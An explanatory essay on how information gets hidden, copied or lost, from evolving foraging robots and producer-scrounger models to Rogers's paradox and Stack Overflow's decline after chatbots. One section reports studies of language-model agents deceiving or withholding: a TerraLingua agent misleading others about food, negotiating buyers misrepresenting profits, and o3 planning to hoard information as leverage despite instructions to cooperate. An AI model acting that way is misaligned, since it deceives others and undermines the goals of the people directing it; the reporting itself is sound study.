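Each generation had 100 groups. After ten trials, Mitri and colleagues ranked all 1,000 robots by their individual scores and bred the next generation from the best 200, with some mixing and mutation of genes. They assigned the offspring to groups at random, so a robot was no more related to its groupmates than to any other robot. They gave the first generation random genes, ran the experiment for 500 generations, and repeated it 20 times.

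### How an accidental cue became a liability

Biologists distinguish signals, which evolved to control what others find out, from cues, which reveal information by accident. To measure the cue alone, Mitri and colleagues first made the robots flash blue light at random, half the time, wherever they were. The light still showed where the food was, because robots that found the food stayed there. If five of the ten robots have reached the food, half of the blue light comes from the food disc, which covers only 2.4% of the floor. Within ten generations, these robots had evolved to drive towards blue light.

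The researchers measured how much the light revealed by dividing each robot's view into four quadrants and ranking them from brightest to darkest. They then counted how often the food lay in each. If p₁ is the share of time it lay in the brightest quadrant, p₂ in the second brightest, and so on, the uncertainty about its direction is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

H is largest, at ln 4 or about 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in any quadrant. The information index is the proportion of this uncertainty that the light removes:

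I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

I is 0 if the light gives no information about where the food is, and 1 if the food is always in the quadrant with the same brightness rank. If the food were in the brightest quadrant half the time, in the second brightest a quarter of the time, and in each of the other two an eighth of the time, the value of I would be 0.125.

In the main experiment, the robots' genes also controlled when they used the light. At first they shone it about half the time everywhere, as in the random version. As they became better at finding food and staying there, the index rose to a peak of 0.12 at generation 16, close to the value in the example. Other robots evolved to follow the light, and the area around the food became crowded. A robot that turned off its light while feeding attracted fewer competitors, so it tended to score more and leave more offspring.

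The index fell sharply between generations 16 and 46. After generation 52, robots shone their lights less often near the food than near the poison or elsewhere. Their tendency to follow light changed later than their use of it. That tendency kept growing until about generation 36, then weakened until about generation 200.

### Why the light never went out

The robots kept giving away a little information for the rest of the experiment and remained slightly attracted to blue light. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking benefit of hiding. If a feeding robot loses 30 points for each extra competitor and its light attracts two, turning the light off saves it 60 points. Once most robots have turned their lights off, light is a poor guide to food and fewer robots follow it. If a light then attracts only 0.2 extra competitors on average, turning it off saves just 6 points.

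Meanwhile, mutation keeps producing robots that light up near food. In a standard approximation from genetics, a harmful trait that mutation creates at rate u and selection removes at rate s settles at a frequency of about u/s. If u is 1%, the trait settles at 5% of the population when s is 20%, and at 20% when s is 5%. Weak selection therefore leaves a lot of variation. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never emitted light near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. The robots also varied in how they responded to blue light, and about a third avoided it altogether.

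The data only partly support this explanation. If it is right, selection against shining near food should be strongest when robots are most attracted to light. The correlation was in the predicted direction but averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 lines.

Mitri and colleagues also tested the role of mutation by cutting the rates of mutation and gene mixing a hundredfold from generation 250 onwards. The u/s formula predicts that light near the food would almost disappear if selection stayed equally strong and had enough time. It fell by a third, from 12% of the time to 8%. This average may be misleading, because the reported standard deviation between lines was 0.24. With an average this low, that is possible only if a few lines shone most of the time and the rest hardly at all.

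Even so, the robots' lights revealed as much about the food as before. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots also became better foragers, so although each one shone less, more of them gathered at the food. A robot that switches off its light must still be at the food to feed, so some of the information it reveals depends on how well it forages. Mitri and colleagues compare this to small rodents on the forest floor, where natural selection can favour those that move more quietly but none can move silently.

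### Robots that gained by sharing

The same laboratory had already found that such robots can evolve to help one another find food. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, used nearly the same arena but varied two things. Groups consisted either of ten genetically identical robots or of ten unrelated ones, and the researchers bred either from the best individual robots or from all the robots in the best groups. They then compared each combination with robots whose blue lights they had disabled:

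| | Best robots reproduce | Best groups reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical robots** | Lights raised scores | Lights raised scores |
| **Unrelated robots** | Lights lowered scores | Lights raised scores |

In every case, a robot loses points by drawing others to the food. But a robot with genetically identical groupmates helps copies of its own genes by doing so, and a robot in a group that reproduces together benefits from the group's success. Either condition was enough to produce useful signals. Only unrelated robots that reproduced according to their individual scores, as in the 2009 experiment, did worse with lights than without them.

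Useful signals took two forms. Among identical robots with group selection, 12 of the 20 lines evolved to shine near the food and approach light, while the other eight shone near the poison and mostly avoided light. Food signallers scored about 260 points and poison signallers about 197, yet none of these lines switched to the better system over the last 200 generations. A robot that started shining near food would have driven away groupmates that had evolved to avoid light, so switching would have lowered the group's score at first.

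Floreano and colleagues describe the unrelated robots as deceptive, because they shone their lights far from the food and other robots still approached them. Concealment better describes what the 2009 robots did. Their light still carried a little information about where the food was, and robots might have stopped following it altogether if it had regularly misled them.

Relatedness has a similar effect in bacteria. In a selection experiment described in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, the bacteria's signaling system partly broke down when the interacting cells were less closely related.

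An accidental cue can also develop into a signal if both sides benefit. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) put pairs of simulated agents on a circular track with a nest and five feeding sites, only one of which had food. One agent, the sender, could detect the food but could communicate with the other, the receiver, only in the nest, away from the food. The pair's score depended on how long the receiver spent at the site with food.

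Receivers in 38 of 40 populations relied on when the signal began, although the researchers had expected senders to vary its strength. A sender returned to the nest sooner when the food was close, so its arrival time revealed the distance before any signalling had evolved. After 25,000 generations, receivers spent about 47% of the scored time at the food, compared with at most 20% without communication. The sender's movements revealed information, as the feeding robots' crowding did, but here no robot lost anything when the receiver used it, so selection strengthened the connection instead of weakening it.

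Agents that don't signal are not always hiding something. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of robots that shared the same genes and the same score, and whose feeding area had room for both. When the robots had a compass that pointed to the food, they did not use their signal, which gave them no new information. Without the compass, one of three runs in a small arena evolved a signal for food, one evolved a beacon that was always on, and one did not use signals. All three scored about the same. The compass result comes from a single run, but it shows why researchers need to know whether information is valuable before they interpret a lack of signalling as concealment.

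### Reinforcement learners that watch their neighbours

Agents that learn during their lives also come to follow successful neighbours, as the robots did in the first half of their history. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to 50 agents. The agents could see each other and whether each had recently found food, but not the food itself. Each agent earned a reward only for the food it found itself. When they could see far enough, the agents learned to wander until a successful neighbour appeared and then head straight for it.

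Competition changed when following another agent was worthwhile. In one version, collected food disappeared for a while only for the agent that had collected it, so a follower could still eat. In the competitive version, it disappeared for everyone. Agents in that version learned to follow only when they could see far enough that the food might have grown back by the time they reached it. With a shorter view, they arrived too early and gained nothing.

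The robots' later concealment could not develop here, because a successful agent had no way to hide its success. Reinforcement learners can learn to stay silent when speaking has an obvious disadvantage. In *Strategic Communication under Threat*, La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues (2025) trained a pursuer that could ask for its target's position only by revealing its own, at the risk of being shot. It learned to ask selectively, but its reward also included a penalty for each question, which made this easier to learn.

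Hiding food would be harder to learn than to evolve. A robot loses nothing at the moment it shines its light, and competitors arrive later, perhaps because of another robot's light. A reinforcement learner has to connect the loss to its earlier action, whereas selection only compares the total scores of robots with different habits. Individual learners may therefore take longer to stop shining their lights, or fail to stop, even when stopping would raise their scores.

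### Language models trading on private information

Language-model agents can keep a secret from their first message onward, and can lie about it. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested what they do when information is worth money. Three agents trade a security that pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. Each has part of the information needed to work out the answer. They take turns to buy or sell for three, six or nine rounds, and every trade moves the price. If an agent reveals what it knows too early, the others can trade on it first.

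In half of the settings, agents could post public comments. They also wrote private notes for their own later use. Across eight models and thousands of markets, the private notes averaged 83.5 words and the public comments 40. Galanis calls this difference information hoarding, but length alone is weak evidence, since an agent may need more words to reason about a trade than to comment on it. A language model also judged whether each comment revealed the agent's information, avoided it or stated the opposite, which is a better measure. It showed that agents were most guarded in the first round, when their information was worth most.

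The agents did not plan their secrecy well. An agent has nothing to lose by telling the truth after its last trade. The agents did reveal more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which the prompt mentioned as possible final rounds, and the odds of a more guarded comment were about half as high in round 3 as in round 1. But they also revealed more in rounds 3 and 6 of markets that everyone knew would last nine rounds. The first two traders, whose last turns came just before the market ended, did not become clearly more open on those turns. Instructing agents to think strategically about future rounds barely changed what they disclosed.

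The robots evolved to hide the location of food because those that shone near it left fewer offspring. The models, by contrast, were guarded about sharing information from the start, before any rival had used it against them. Their caution must have come from their earlier training or from the prompt, so there is no reason to expect it to fade when others stop paying attention, the way selection for hiding did among the robots.

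However, a trader is like the robot at the food in one respect, since neither can use its discovery without leaving a cue. A trader who knows that the answer is yes can profit only by buying, which raises the price for everyone to see. This is a likely reason why allowing comments made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the final price. The other traders still have to interpret the cue, and in the hardest markets the typical final price was no better than a coin toss.

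### How often language models hide or mislead

In competitive settings, language-model agents seem to omit information much more often than they lie about it. In the bargaining experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers negotiated with suppliers who did not know how much the goods were worth to the buyers. Buyers truthfully disclosed their type in about half of their turns and gave a deceptive answer in only 1.4% to 4.0%, depending on the type. Some also described terms as barely acceptable when their private reasoning showed a large profit.

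One language-model agent hid food by misdirection, much as the robots had. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where agents forage on a grid and leave written notes for one another, an agent posted a warning that there was little food in the south. In its reasoning, it wrote that it wanted to mislead the others and have "a clear path". The study reports that deception was rare, even though food was scarce in most settings and an agent died if it ran out of energy. Agents regularly announced which food they were heading for, sometimes with its exact position. One asked the others to adjust their routes, so an announcement can also be a way to claim food before a competitor does.

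Agents can also be bad at keeping secrets when they need to. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) describes a game in which a group has to identify an outsider without revealing the group's secret. The agents could usually tell who the outsider was but still lost, because their answers revealed too much.

### Withholding with no rival

Agents can withhold information even when they are not rivals. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten agents running the same model tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept its copy, and completing a task took nothing from other agents. All the agents had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking for information,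 answering requests and submitting tasks. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, and those built on OpenAI's o3 completed 34.

To find the cause, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the best possible result, so it understood how to ask for information and finish tasks. When the software made the requests and o3 only answered them, o3 reached 15%. In 39% of its private reasoning entries, o3 explicitly planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such entries.

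The second test is a less reliable measure of willingness to share than it looks. The smaller o3-mini gave about 95 truthful answers per 100 requests when agents made their own requests, yet its score dropped from 50% to 17% of the maximum when the software made the requests for them. The large number of automatic requests may have caused problems unrelated to withholding. The case for deliberate withholding is stronger for o3 because of its written plans.

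These agents bargained with information even though they had nothing to gain by it, whereas unrelated robots in the robot experiments hid food because sharing it lowered their own scores. Making the robots' interests coincide was a remedy that turned their lights into useful signals. But o3's interests already did not conflict with those of the other agents, and an instruction to cooperate was not enough. A bonus for each piece of information shared, worth a tenth of a completed task, nearly tripled its output to about 100 tasks. Telling it exactly what to do, including to send information to any agent that asked, raised its output by 83% without changing the rewards.

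## Who pays to find things out when others can copy

An information source can shrink even when nobody attacks it or hides anything, because copying an answer takes less effort than working it out. A robot that shone its light near food lost points to the competitors it attracted. By contrast, a villager who finds the safe well loses nothing when others copy her, but they then have less reason to test wells themselves. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed with a simple model that copying can spread until nobody is better off for it.

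### Rogers's paradox

Suppose the right answer is worth 10 points. Finding it out always works but uses up 4 points, leaving a net gain of 6. Copying uses up no points, but a copied answer may be out of date. If copies are right 90% of the time, copying brings 9 points on average, so more people copy. More of the answers in circulation are then copies of older copies, which are less likely to be right. Copying stops spreading when copies are right only 60% of the time, because everyone then gains 6 points on average, the same as if nobody could copy.

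Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, gives a formula for how many people must keep finding out. The right answer changes with probability u from one generation to the next, and each copier copies a random member of the previous generation. If a share h of people find out for themselves, the chance that a copy is right settles at

a = (1 − u)h / [u + (1 − u)h]

With u = 0.1, the results are:

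| Share who find out | Chance a copy is right | A copier earns | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 90% | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 25% | 69% | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 17% | 60% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 47% | 4.7 | 4.9 |

The group would do best if just under half of its members found things out for themselves. But at that point a copier earns about 8 and a member who doesn't copy earns 6, so members switch to copying until only one in six still finds things out.

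If answers change faster, more people have to find them out for themselves. Three in eight people must do so when u is 0.2, and at 0.4 or above copying isn't worthwhile at all. If answers never change and copies are perfect, each answer needs to be found only once. But copies are often faulty, and if one in ten goes wrong, 13% of people must keep finding answers out for themselves even if the answers never change.

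### Copying first and checking afterwards

People do benefit from learning from one another, so later researchers looked for what the model leaves out. In 2007 Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed that people copy first, check whether the answer works, and find out for themselves only if it fails. If checking reduces the payoff by 1 and copies are right 60% of the time, someone who checks gets 10 − 1 − 0.4 × 4 = 7.4, more than the 6 that everyone else gets.

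Checking therefore spreads, and copies become more reliable because checkers correct the errors they find. According to Le's formulas, the population settles where copies are right 83% of the time and everyone earns 8.3. At that point, about five in nine people check, and the rest copy blindly, relying on the checkers.

This works only if a check costs less than 2.4. A cook can check a copied recipe by tasting the dish, and a programmer can check copied code by running it. But checking that a well is still safe may take as much work as the original water test.

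### When people copy from AI

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to the model. At each step, the system matches the population's average knowledge, and anyone can copy from it without penalty. In their simulations of 1,000 people, the population did no better than one in which everyone learned alone.

Collins and colleagues then tried making the AI unavailable whenever people could expect to do better by themselves. People relied on it much less, but the average did not improve. It did improve when people could check for themselves whether the AI's answer was wrong. A likely reason is that a check reveals which answers are wrong, which people can't tell from knowing how reliable a source is on average.

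The gain from checking shrank when each use of the AI made people a tenth worse at finding things out. The gain returned when people could also copy from each other, even though this took more effort than copying from the AI. The population also did much better when the AI could easily and reliably investigate the world for itself, since it then no longer depended entirely on what people already knew.

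In Le's version, the text people write trains the next AI model. People who ask the AI repeat its answers, so only those who find out for themselves add anything new. If finding out costs 30% of what an answer is worth, the AI ends up right 70% of the time, however it is built. A more accurate AI would attract more users, leaving fewer people to supply it with new answers.

The paradox is weaker if some people find things out more easily than others. Le gave each person a cost between 0 and 6 for finding an answer worth 10. People with low costs kept finding the answer themselves, and the average payoff was 8.4 with the AI, compared with 7.0 without it. The gains went to the people with the highest costs.

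Le tested the part of this model that covers copying on real language models, but did not test the part that covers people's choices. The test used 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities, and a series of small language models that each trained partly on the previous one's output. In one setting, 30% of the training text was fresh and 40% of the people moved between generations. Models that built on their predecessor's weights named an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with at most 3% for models trained only on fresh text.

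Copying can also spread mistakes faster. In *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (2026), very simple learners passed their tentative solutions to one another. Sharing sped up the learning of both right and wrong solutions, so the population as a whole did not gain.

A population can even end up worse off than before. In Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, people work in pairs, and each contribution benefits both partners. In one example, a person's own work costs 2 and is worth 2.25 to each partner. Using AI costs 1.5, but its output gets worse as more people use it, because later models train on that output. The population settles at the point where half use AI and an AI contribution is worth 1.75 to each partner. Everyone then earns 2.25, down from 2.5 before AI. Poor work in this model also hurts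 the partner, whereas a copier's mistake in Rogers's model immediately hurts only the copier.

### Producers and scroungers

In 1981, the biologists Chris Barnard and Richard Sibly published a similar model for animals that feed in groups and applied it to captive flocks of house sparrows. In the model, some animals, the producers, search for food. Others, the scroungers, watch the producers and join them when they find something.

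Suppose ten birds feed together and each find contains 20 seeds. The finder eats 6 before the scroungers arrive, and then they all share the other 14 equally. If four birds search and six scrounge, a finder gets 6 + 14/7 = 8 seeds. Each scrounger gets only 2 seeds per find, but it joins all four finds, so it also gets 8. In general, the two roles pay equally when

share of producers = (finder's advantage / size of the find) + (1 / group size)

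which is 6/20 + 1/10 = 0.4 in this example.

The birds lose more from scrounging than the people in Rogers's model lose from copying. If all ten birds searched, each would eat 20 seeds instead of 8. An answer is a public good, so a copier takes nothing from the person who found it, but a scrounger eats seeds the finder would have eaten. The reinforcement learners that headed for successful neighbours in Muñoz-Gil and colleagues' competitive version were scroungers in this sense.

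The finder's advantage keeps most producers searching. Without it, the formula predicts a single producer, which gets 2 of the 20 seeds it finds. If searching used up the energy in 3 seeds, even that bird would stop, although the flock would lose 20 seeds to save 3.

### Buying information about a shared risk

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of eight people deciding whether to help prevent a disaster. Each member has 1 unit and can contribute 0.1. The group is safe if enough members contribute; otherwise, each member loses its unit with probability r. The number of contributions needed varies, and nobody knows it unless someone pays 0.01 to find out.

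A buyer pays for this number, tells the group, and contributes if the group needs at least four contributions. An information free-rider follows the same contribution rule if another member has bought the number, and otherwise contributes nothing. The population also includes members who always contribute, members who never do, and members who buy and share the number but never contribute. Members tend to imitate others who earn more.

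Buyers and free-riders coexist because the value of buying depends on how many others buy. A second purchase in the same group adds nothing. If 10% of the population buys, a member has no buyer among the other seven in its group about 48% of the time, so its own purchase often matters. If 30% buy, that falls to 8%, and free-riding is more attractive.

Chance also helps both types survive when one has a small advantage. With the amount of randomness in this model, a member that earns 0.01 less than another has only a 50.75% probability of imitating it. Members also occasionally switch strategy at random.

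Buyers earn more than free-riders once the risk is high enough for groups to start cooperating. A buyer's group always has the information, while a free-rider's group sometimes lacks it and is then more likely to fail. At lower risk, buyers earn less than free-riders because they pay for the information and contribute more often, while avoiding a failure is worth less when the disaster is unlikely.

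Information is never worth more than 0.1, the cost of a contribution, because a member who contributes without knowing the number wastes at most 0.1. When members could not share what they bought, information priced at 0.01 helped groups succeed at nearly every level of risk. At 0.1, few members bought it, and groups did worse than when they had no option to buy.

Buyers and free-riders both follow a crude rule. Neither contributes when a group needs two contributions, so the group fails unless two of its members always contribute. Members would get more out of the information if they contributed only when their contribution was likely to decide the outcome.

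### How buyers limit false information

Fernández Domingos and colleagues also placed 100 members on a network where they could pass information to their neighbours. Groups succeeded more often, but in some settings far fewer members bought information, because more of them could get it for free.

The researchers then added sources that always reported that no contributions were needed. Free-riders believe the first message they receive, so those who heard the false report first did not contribute. Buyers know the true number, so they cannot be fooled, and each sends out a true message that may reach free-riders before the false one does. As a result, false information mostly stayed close to its sources, and it spread further when there were fewer buyers. The researchers did not set the number of buyers, however, so other differences between the populations could explain part of this pattern.

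When groups usually needed many contributions, the share that succeeded fell from 81% to 12% with 20 false sources among the 100 members. Part of this drop occurred because the false sources never contributed. With 20 members who neither contributed nor sent messages in their place, 41% of groups succeeded, so false messages account for 29 points of the 69-point drop.

The population recovered after the researchers removed the false sources. While the sources were active, each free-rider saved 0.01 by no longer buying but left its neighbours a little more exposed to false reports, a harm it had no reason to consider.

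### Cheap links and a single producer

If information is easy to pass on, one producer may be enough for an entire network. In *Self-organizing Networks of Information Gathering Cognitive Agents* (Alaa, Ahuja and van der Schaar, 2015), agents decide how much information to produce and whom to connect to. Information travels through intermediaries, so one link can give an agent access to everything in the network.

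Suppose each of 100 agents wants 12 units of information and can either produce them at a cost of 1 per unit or pay for a link to copy another agent's. If a link costs more than 12, each agent produces its own 12 units and forms no links. If a link costs 5 and all agents would discover the same things, exactly one agent produces 12 units and the other 99 each pay for a link to it. No agent gains by changing, because the producer has nobody to copy from and any other agent would pay 12 to produce what it now gets for 5.

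This arrangement lowers the total cost from 1,200 to 507, and every agent still has its 12 units. But the whole network depends on one agent, which pays more than twice as much as any other.

Alaa and colleagues found that a single producer is the only stable outcome when links are cheap and the agents' information is redundant. If each agent discovers something different, one agent may still produce everything, but the agents can also divide the work, and in some stable arrangements every agent produces a little. Even then, cheap links can sharply reduce the total. With expensive links, 100 agents produce 1,200 different units between them, but with cheap links they produce only 12, because each agent stops once it has access to enough for itself.

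### Watching too many others

Copying can also reduce the independent judgement that makes other people's choices informative. In Palasek (2014), *Non-Cooperativity in Bayesian Social Learning*, 15 simulated agents search 15 hiding places for a reward that occasionally moves. They take turns looking where they think the reward is most likely to be. The others see where an agent looks but not what it finds, and treat its choice as a clue.

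Agents benefit from using a few of one another's choices as clues. If they use too many, they follow one another to the same wrong places, and each new choice reflects earlier choices instead of fresh evidence. The group did best when each agent used about 20% of the choices it could have observed.

A single agent does better by watching more. When the others watch at a rate of 20%, Palasek's fitted curve puts the best rate for one agent at about 51%. That agent gets more clues, and its habits hardly affect how much the group follows false trails. If every agent watches more, their choices become less informative and the best rate for each drops. The curve implies that the agents would settle at about 34%, well above what is best for the group. Palasek compares independent information to an overused common pasture.

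An AI system that gathers everyone's views and returns them to the same people may have a similar effect. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that if such a system updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across many environments. Systems trained on local or specialised data did improve learning, and replacing them with one global system worsened learning about at least one aspect of the world.

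Making every finding public doesn't always solve the problem. In Liang and Mu (2018), *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps*, people take turns choosing a source of information, and everyone sees all the results. A researcher studying depression, for example, may prefer a measurement that scientists already know how to interpret, because a better one may need years of groundwork that would mostly benefit later researchers. If each researcher chooses what is most useful at the moment, the field can keep using the poorer measurement forever and learn more slowly than it could. Liang and Mu show that providing the right kind of information for free can help, as can rewarding people for what they learn over many periods.

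### When finding out falls and when it stops

In Rogers's model, fewer people find things out for themselves when they can copy, but some always do as long as answers go out of date. Those who do get a payoff of 6 no matter how many others copy, and people go back to finding things out if copies become too unreliable. People can stop finding things out altogether only if a shortage of fresh answers doesn't lead anyone to start again.

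Producers may not work at all if they keep too little of what they produce. In Baumann and colleagues' model without AI, either everyone works or nobody does. If a contributor gives up 2 and each partner, including the contributor, receives 1.75, nobody works, although two partners would each gain 1.5 if both worked.

When research has fixed costs, a gradual loss of sales to copying can end it suddenly. Suppose a village's water laboratory costs 100 a month to run and sells its results for 2 each. If copying reduces its monthly sales from 80 to 60, it still covers its costs and keeps testing as before. If sales fall to 49, the laboratory closes and the village gets no new results.

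Requiring a minimum number of contributors has a similar effect. If a flood warning needs five people watching five stretches of a river and one leaves, the other four have little reason to continue. Once all five have stopped, nobody gains by returning alone. In Fernández Domingos and colleagues' model, when information is not for sale and groups usually need many contributions, widespread contribution and no contribution are both stable.

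Some people share what they know because others will read it. Suppose writing an answer on a public website takes 4 units of effort, and each reader gives the writer 0.05 units of satisfaction or reputation. The writer needs 80 readers to make the effort worthwhile. In Rogers's model, copying takes nothing from the person who discovered the information, but here the writer's reward shrinks with every reader who gets the answer elsewhere. If some writers stop and the smaller supply of answers attracts fewer readers, the remaining writers also have less reason to continue.

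Production can also stop if people need existing knowledge to make use of new findings. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case. An engineer who tracks down a fault mainly wants to repair one system, but also adds a little to general knowledge. AI advice about the particular case reduces the need for this effort, so people contribute less to general knowledge.

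General knowledge also goes out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock by its precision, which changes as follows:

next stock = 1 / [1 / (stock + new findings) + drift]

A stock of 5 stays at 5 if new findings add 5 and drift is 0.1. Without new findings, it falls to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2. As it falls, knowledge of a particular case becomes less useful because people no longer understand what it means. Effort therefore brings less reward just when the community needs it most. But in Rogers's model, finding things out always brings a reward of 6.

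Acemoglu and colleagues show that general knowledge can disappear entirely if people readily reduce their effort and AI advice is accurate enough. If the advice is somewhat less accurate, whether the community keeps its knowledge depends on how much it started with.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that professional norms, curiosity and duty may keep people working even when AI meets their immediate needs. Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, a reply to the model, objects that it assumes identical generations that don't overlap and people who all want the same things. If general knowledge disappeared, learning would not restart just because some people found it easier, since effort would bring no reward to anyone. People who study because they enjoy it or feel obliged to, however, would keep some general knowledge alive, and others could build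 on it.

Recovering from a collapse is harder than preventing one. A policy summary from the MIT Stone Center proposes temporarily halting AI agents that give such advice until people have rebuilt enough general knowledge, then permanently capping the accuracy of the advice. A cap alone could come too late, because people with very little general knowledge gain almost nothing from the effort needed to rebuild it.

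## Public question sites and encyclopedias after AI chatbots

Users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers launched in 2008, posted about 207,000 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 969 in September 2026. AI chatbots trained partly on the site probably caused most of this decline, although it began before they were released. Wikipedia seems to have changed much less.

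### How the loop works

Before chatbots, a programmer who got an error message she didn't understand might have posted it on Stack Overflow. Someone would have answered, others would have voted on the answer, and a later visitor might have added that the fix no longer worked in version 3. Anyone with the same error could then find all of this by searching. Today a chatbot can answer her in seconds, but the solution stays in one person's chat history, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*.

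Chatbots can answer programming questions partly because earlier programmers posted questions and answers in public. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that LLaMA, one of the last major models whose developers disclosed their training data, learned from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of posting saves time, and one missing question makes little difference. But as chatbots improve and more programmers turn to them, fewer questions and answers appear in public, and the next models and readers have less new material to learn from.

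The company that runs the chatbot may keep the conversation and learn from it, so the knowledge isn't always lost. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) warn in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* that learning from these conversations gives the leading AI companies an advantage over competitors that can learn only from public text.

### The first six months after ChatGPT

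OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next six months, the number of questions and answers posted on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000. To estimate how much of this drop ChatGPT caused, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the site with four others where they expected a smaller effect. Two were programming sites, one in Russian and one in Chinese, chosen because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two covered university-level and research-level mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time.

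The comparison assumes that, without ChatGPT, posting on all five sites would have followed similar trends. For example, if posting falls by 30% on one site and by 10% on the others, posting on the first site is about 22% lower than expected. By this measure, posting on Stack Overflow was 15% lower than expected on average over the six months, and about 25% lower by the end of April 2023. The true effect was probably larger, because some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. For questions alone, the average drop was 10%, though that estimate is less certain.

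The researchers also tested whether Stack Overflow had lost only its weaker posts. They looked at each post's votes five weeks after it appeared. The share of questions with negative scores stayed flat, though it should have fallen if ChatGPT had mainly replaced bad questions. The votes on answers did not change either.

Their second test compared users by experience. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8% among first-time users, about 22% among users with 1 to 100 earlier posts, and about 15% among those with more than 100. Experienced users cut back mainly on answers. The researchers suggest that an answer brings less recognition when fewer developers use the site. A writer who needs a certain number of readers to make the effort worthwhile faces the same problem.

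The same comparison would not work for later years, because AI models soon became much better at mathematics and good ones became available in Russia and China. The other four sites therefore no longer show what would have happened without AI, and the 25% figure describes only the beginning of the decline.

### Fewer than a thousand questions a month

The yearly totals in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) come from the site's own public database:

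| Year | New questions | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 | |

Cornelißen's more recent query of the database gives 1,019 questions for August 2026, 969 for September and 808 for the first 24 days of October.

The counts depend on when someone runs the query. For July 2026, PPC Land reports 1,442 questions and Cornelißen reports 1,175. The database leaves out deleted questions, which could explain that difference. Deletions could not explain why the count for June rose from 1,076 to 1,705. Even the highest of these counts is less than 1% of the 2014 peak.

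The figures count new questions but not readers. About 24 million questions and 36 million answers are still online. In remarks reported by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community argues that this knowledge has not disappeared and that people now access it differently. That is true of the archive, but its answers go out of date as programming tools change.

### How much of the fall AI caused

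The number of new questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, or about 8% a year. At that rate, users would have posted about 1.05 million questions in 2025. The decline was steeper from 2020 to 2022, at about 15% a year, which would have brought the 2025 total to about 820,000. The actual total was roughly 87% to 90% below these projections, so the earlier decline accounts for only a small part of the collapse.

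Some of the gap may have other causes. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points to a 2023 strike by the site's moderators and to changes in its policy on AI-written content. New users also faced problems. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of their 968 posts ran into obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. However, this problem is much older than ChatGPT, and users still posted more than 1.3 million questions in 2022. The poor reception may have made people quicker to leave once they had an alternative.

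The decline may also have been self-reinforcing. If a tenth of users leave because of AI, the rest wait longer for answers, and some of them leave too. The total decline would then be much larger than the part AI caused directly.

Several findings support the view that AI is the main cause of the decline. An earlier study cited in *Beyond Code* (2025) found that ChatGPT's release reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site, so people were not simply abandoning online communities. Posting also fell most for widely used programming languages, which AI models handle best. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to surveys reported in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

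### Which questions disappeared

Basic questions declined fastest on Stack Overflow. Han and colleagues used a language model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python into three levels of difficulty, and checked its labels against 124 questions that four people had all classified the same way. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in topics that the site already covered well.

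Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge "persists", but this is true only of its share of questions, which has grown. If the Python percentages held for the whole site, users posted about 16,400 advanced questions in November 2022 and 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of about 86%. Basic questions fell from about 36,600 to 280, or by 99%.

This differs from the result for the first six months, when votes on questions hardly changed. Votes don't measure difficulty, since a clear beginner's question can be popular. Chatbots also improved over the next two and a half years, so they could replace different kinds of questions than they did at first.

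### Wikipedia

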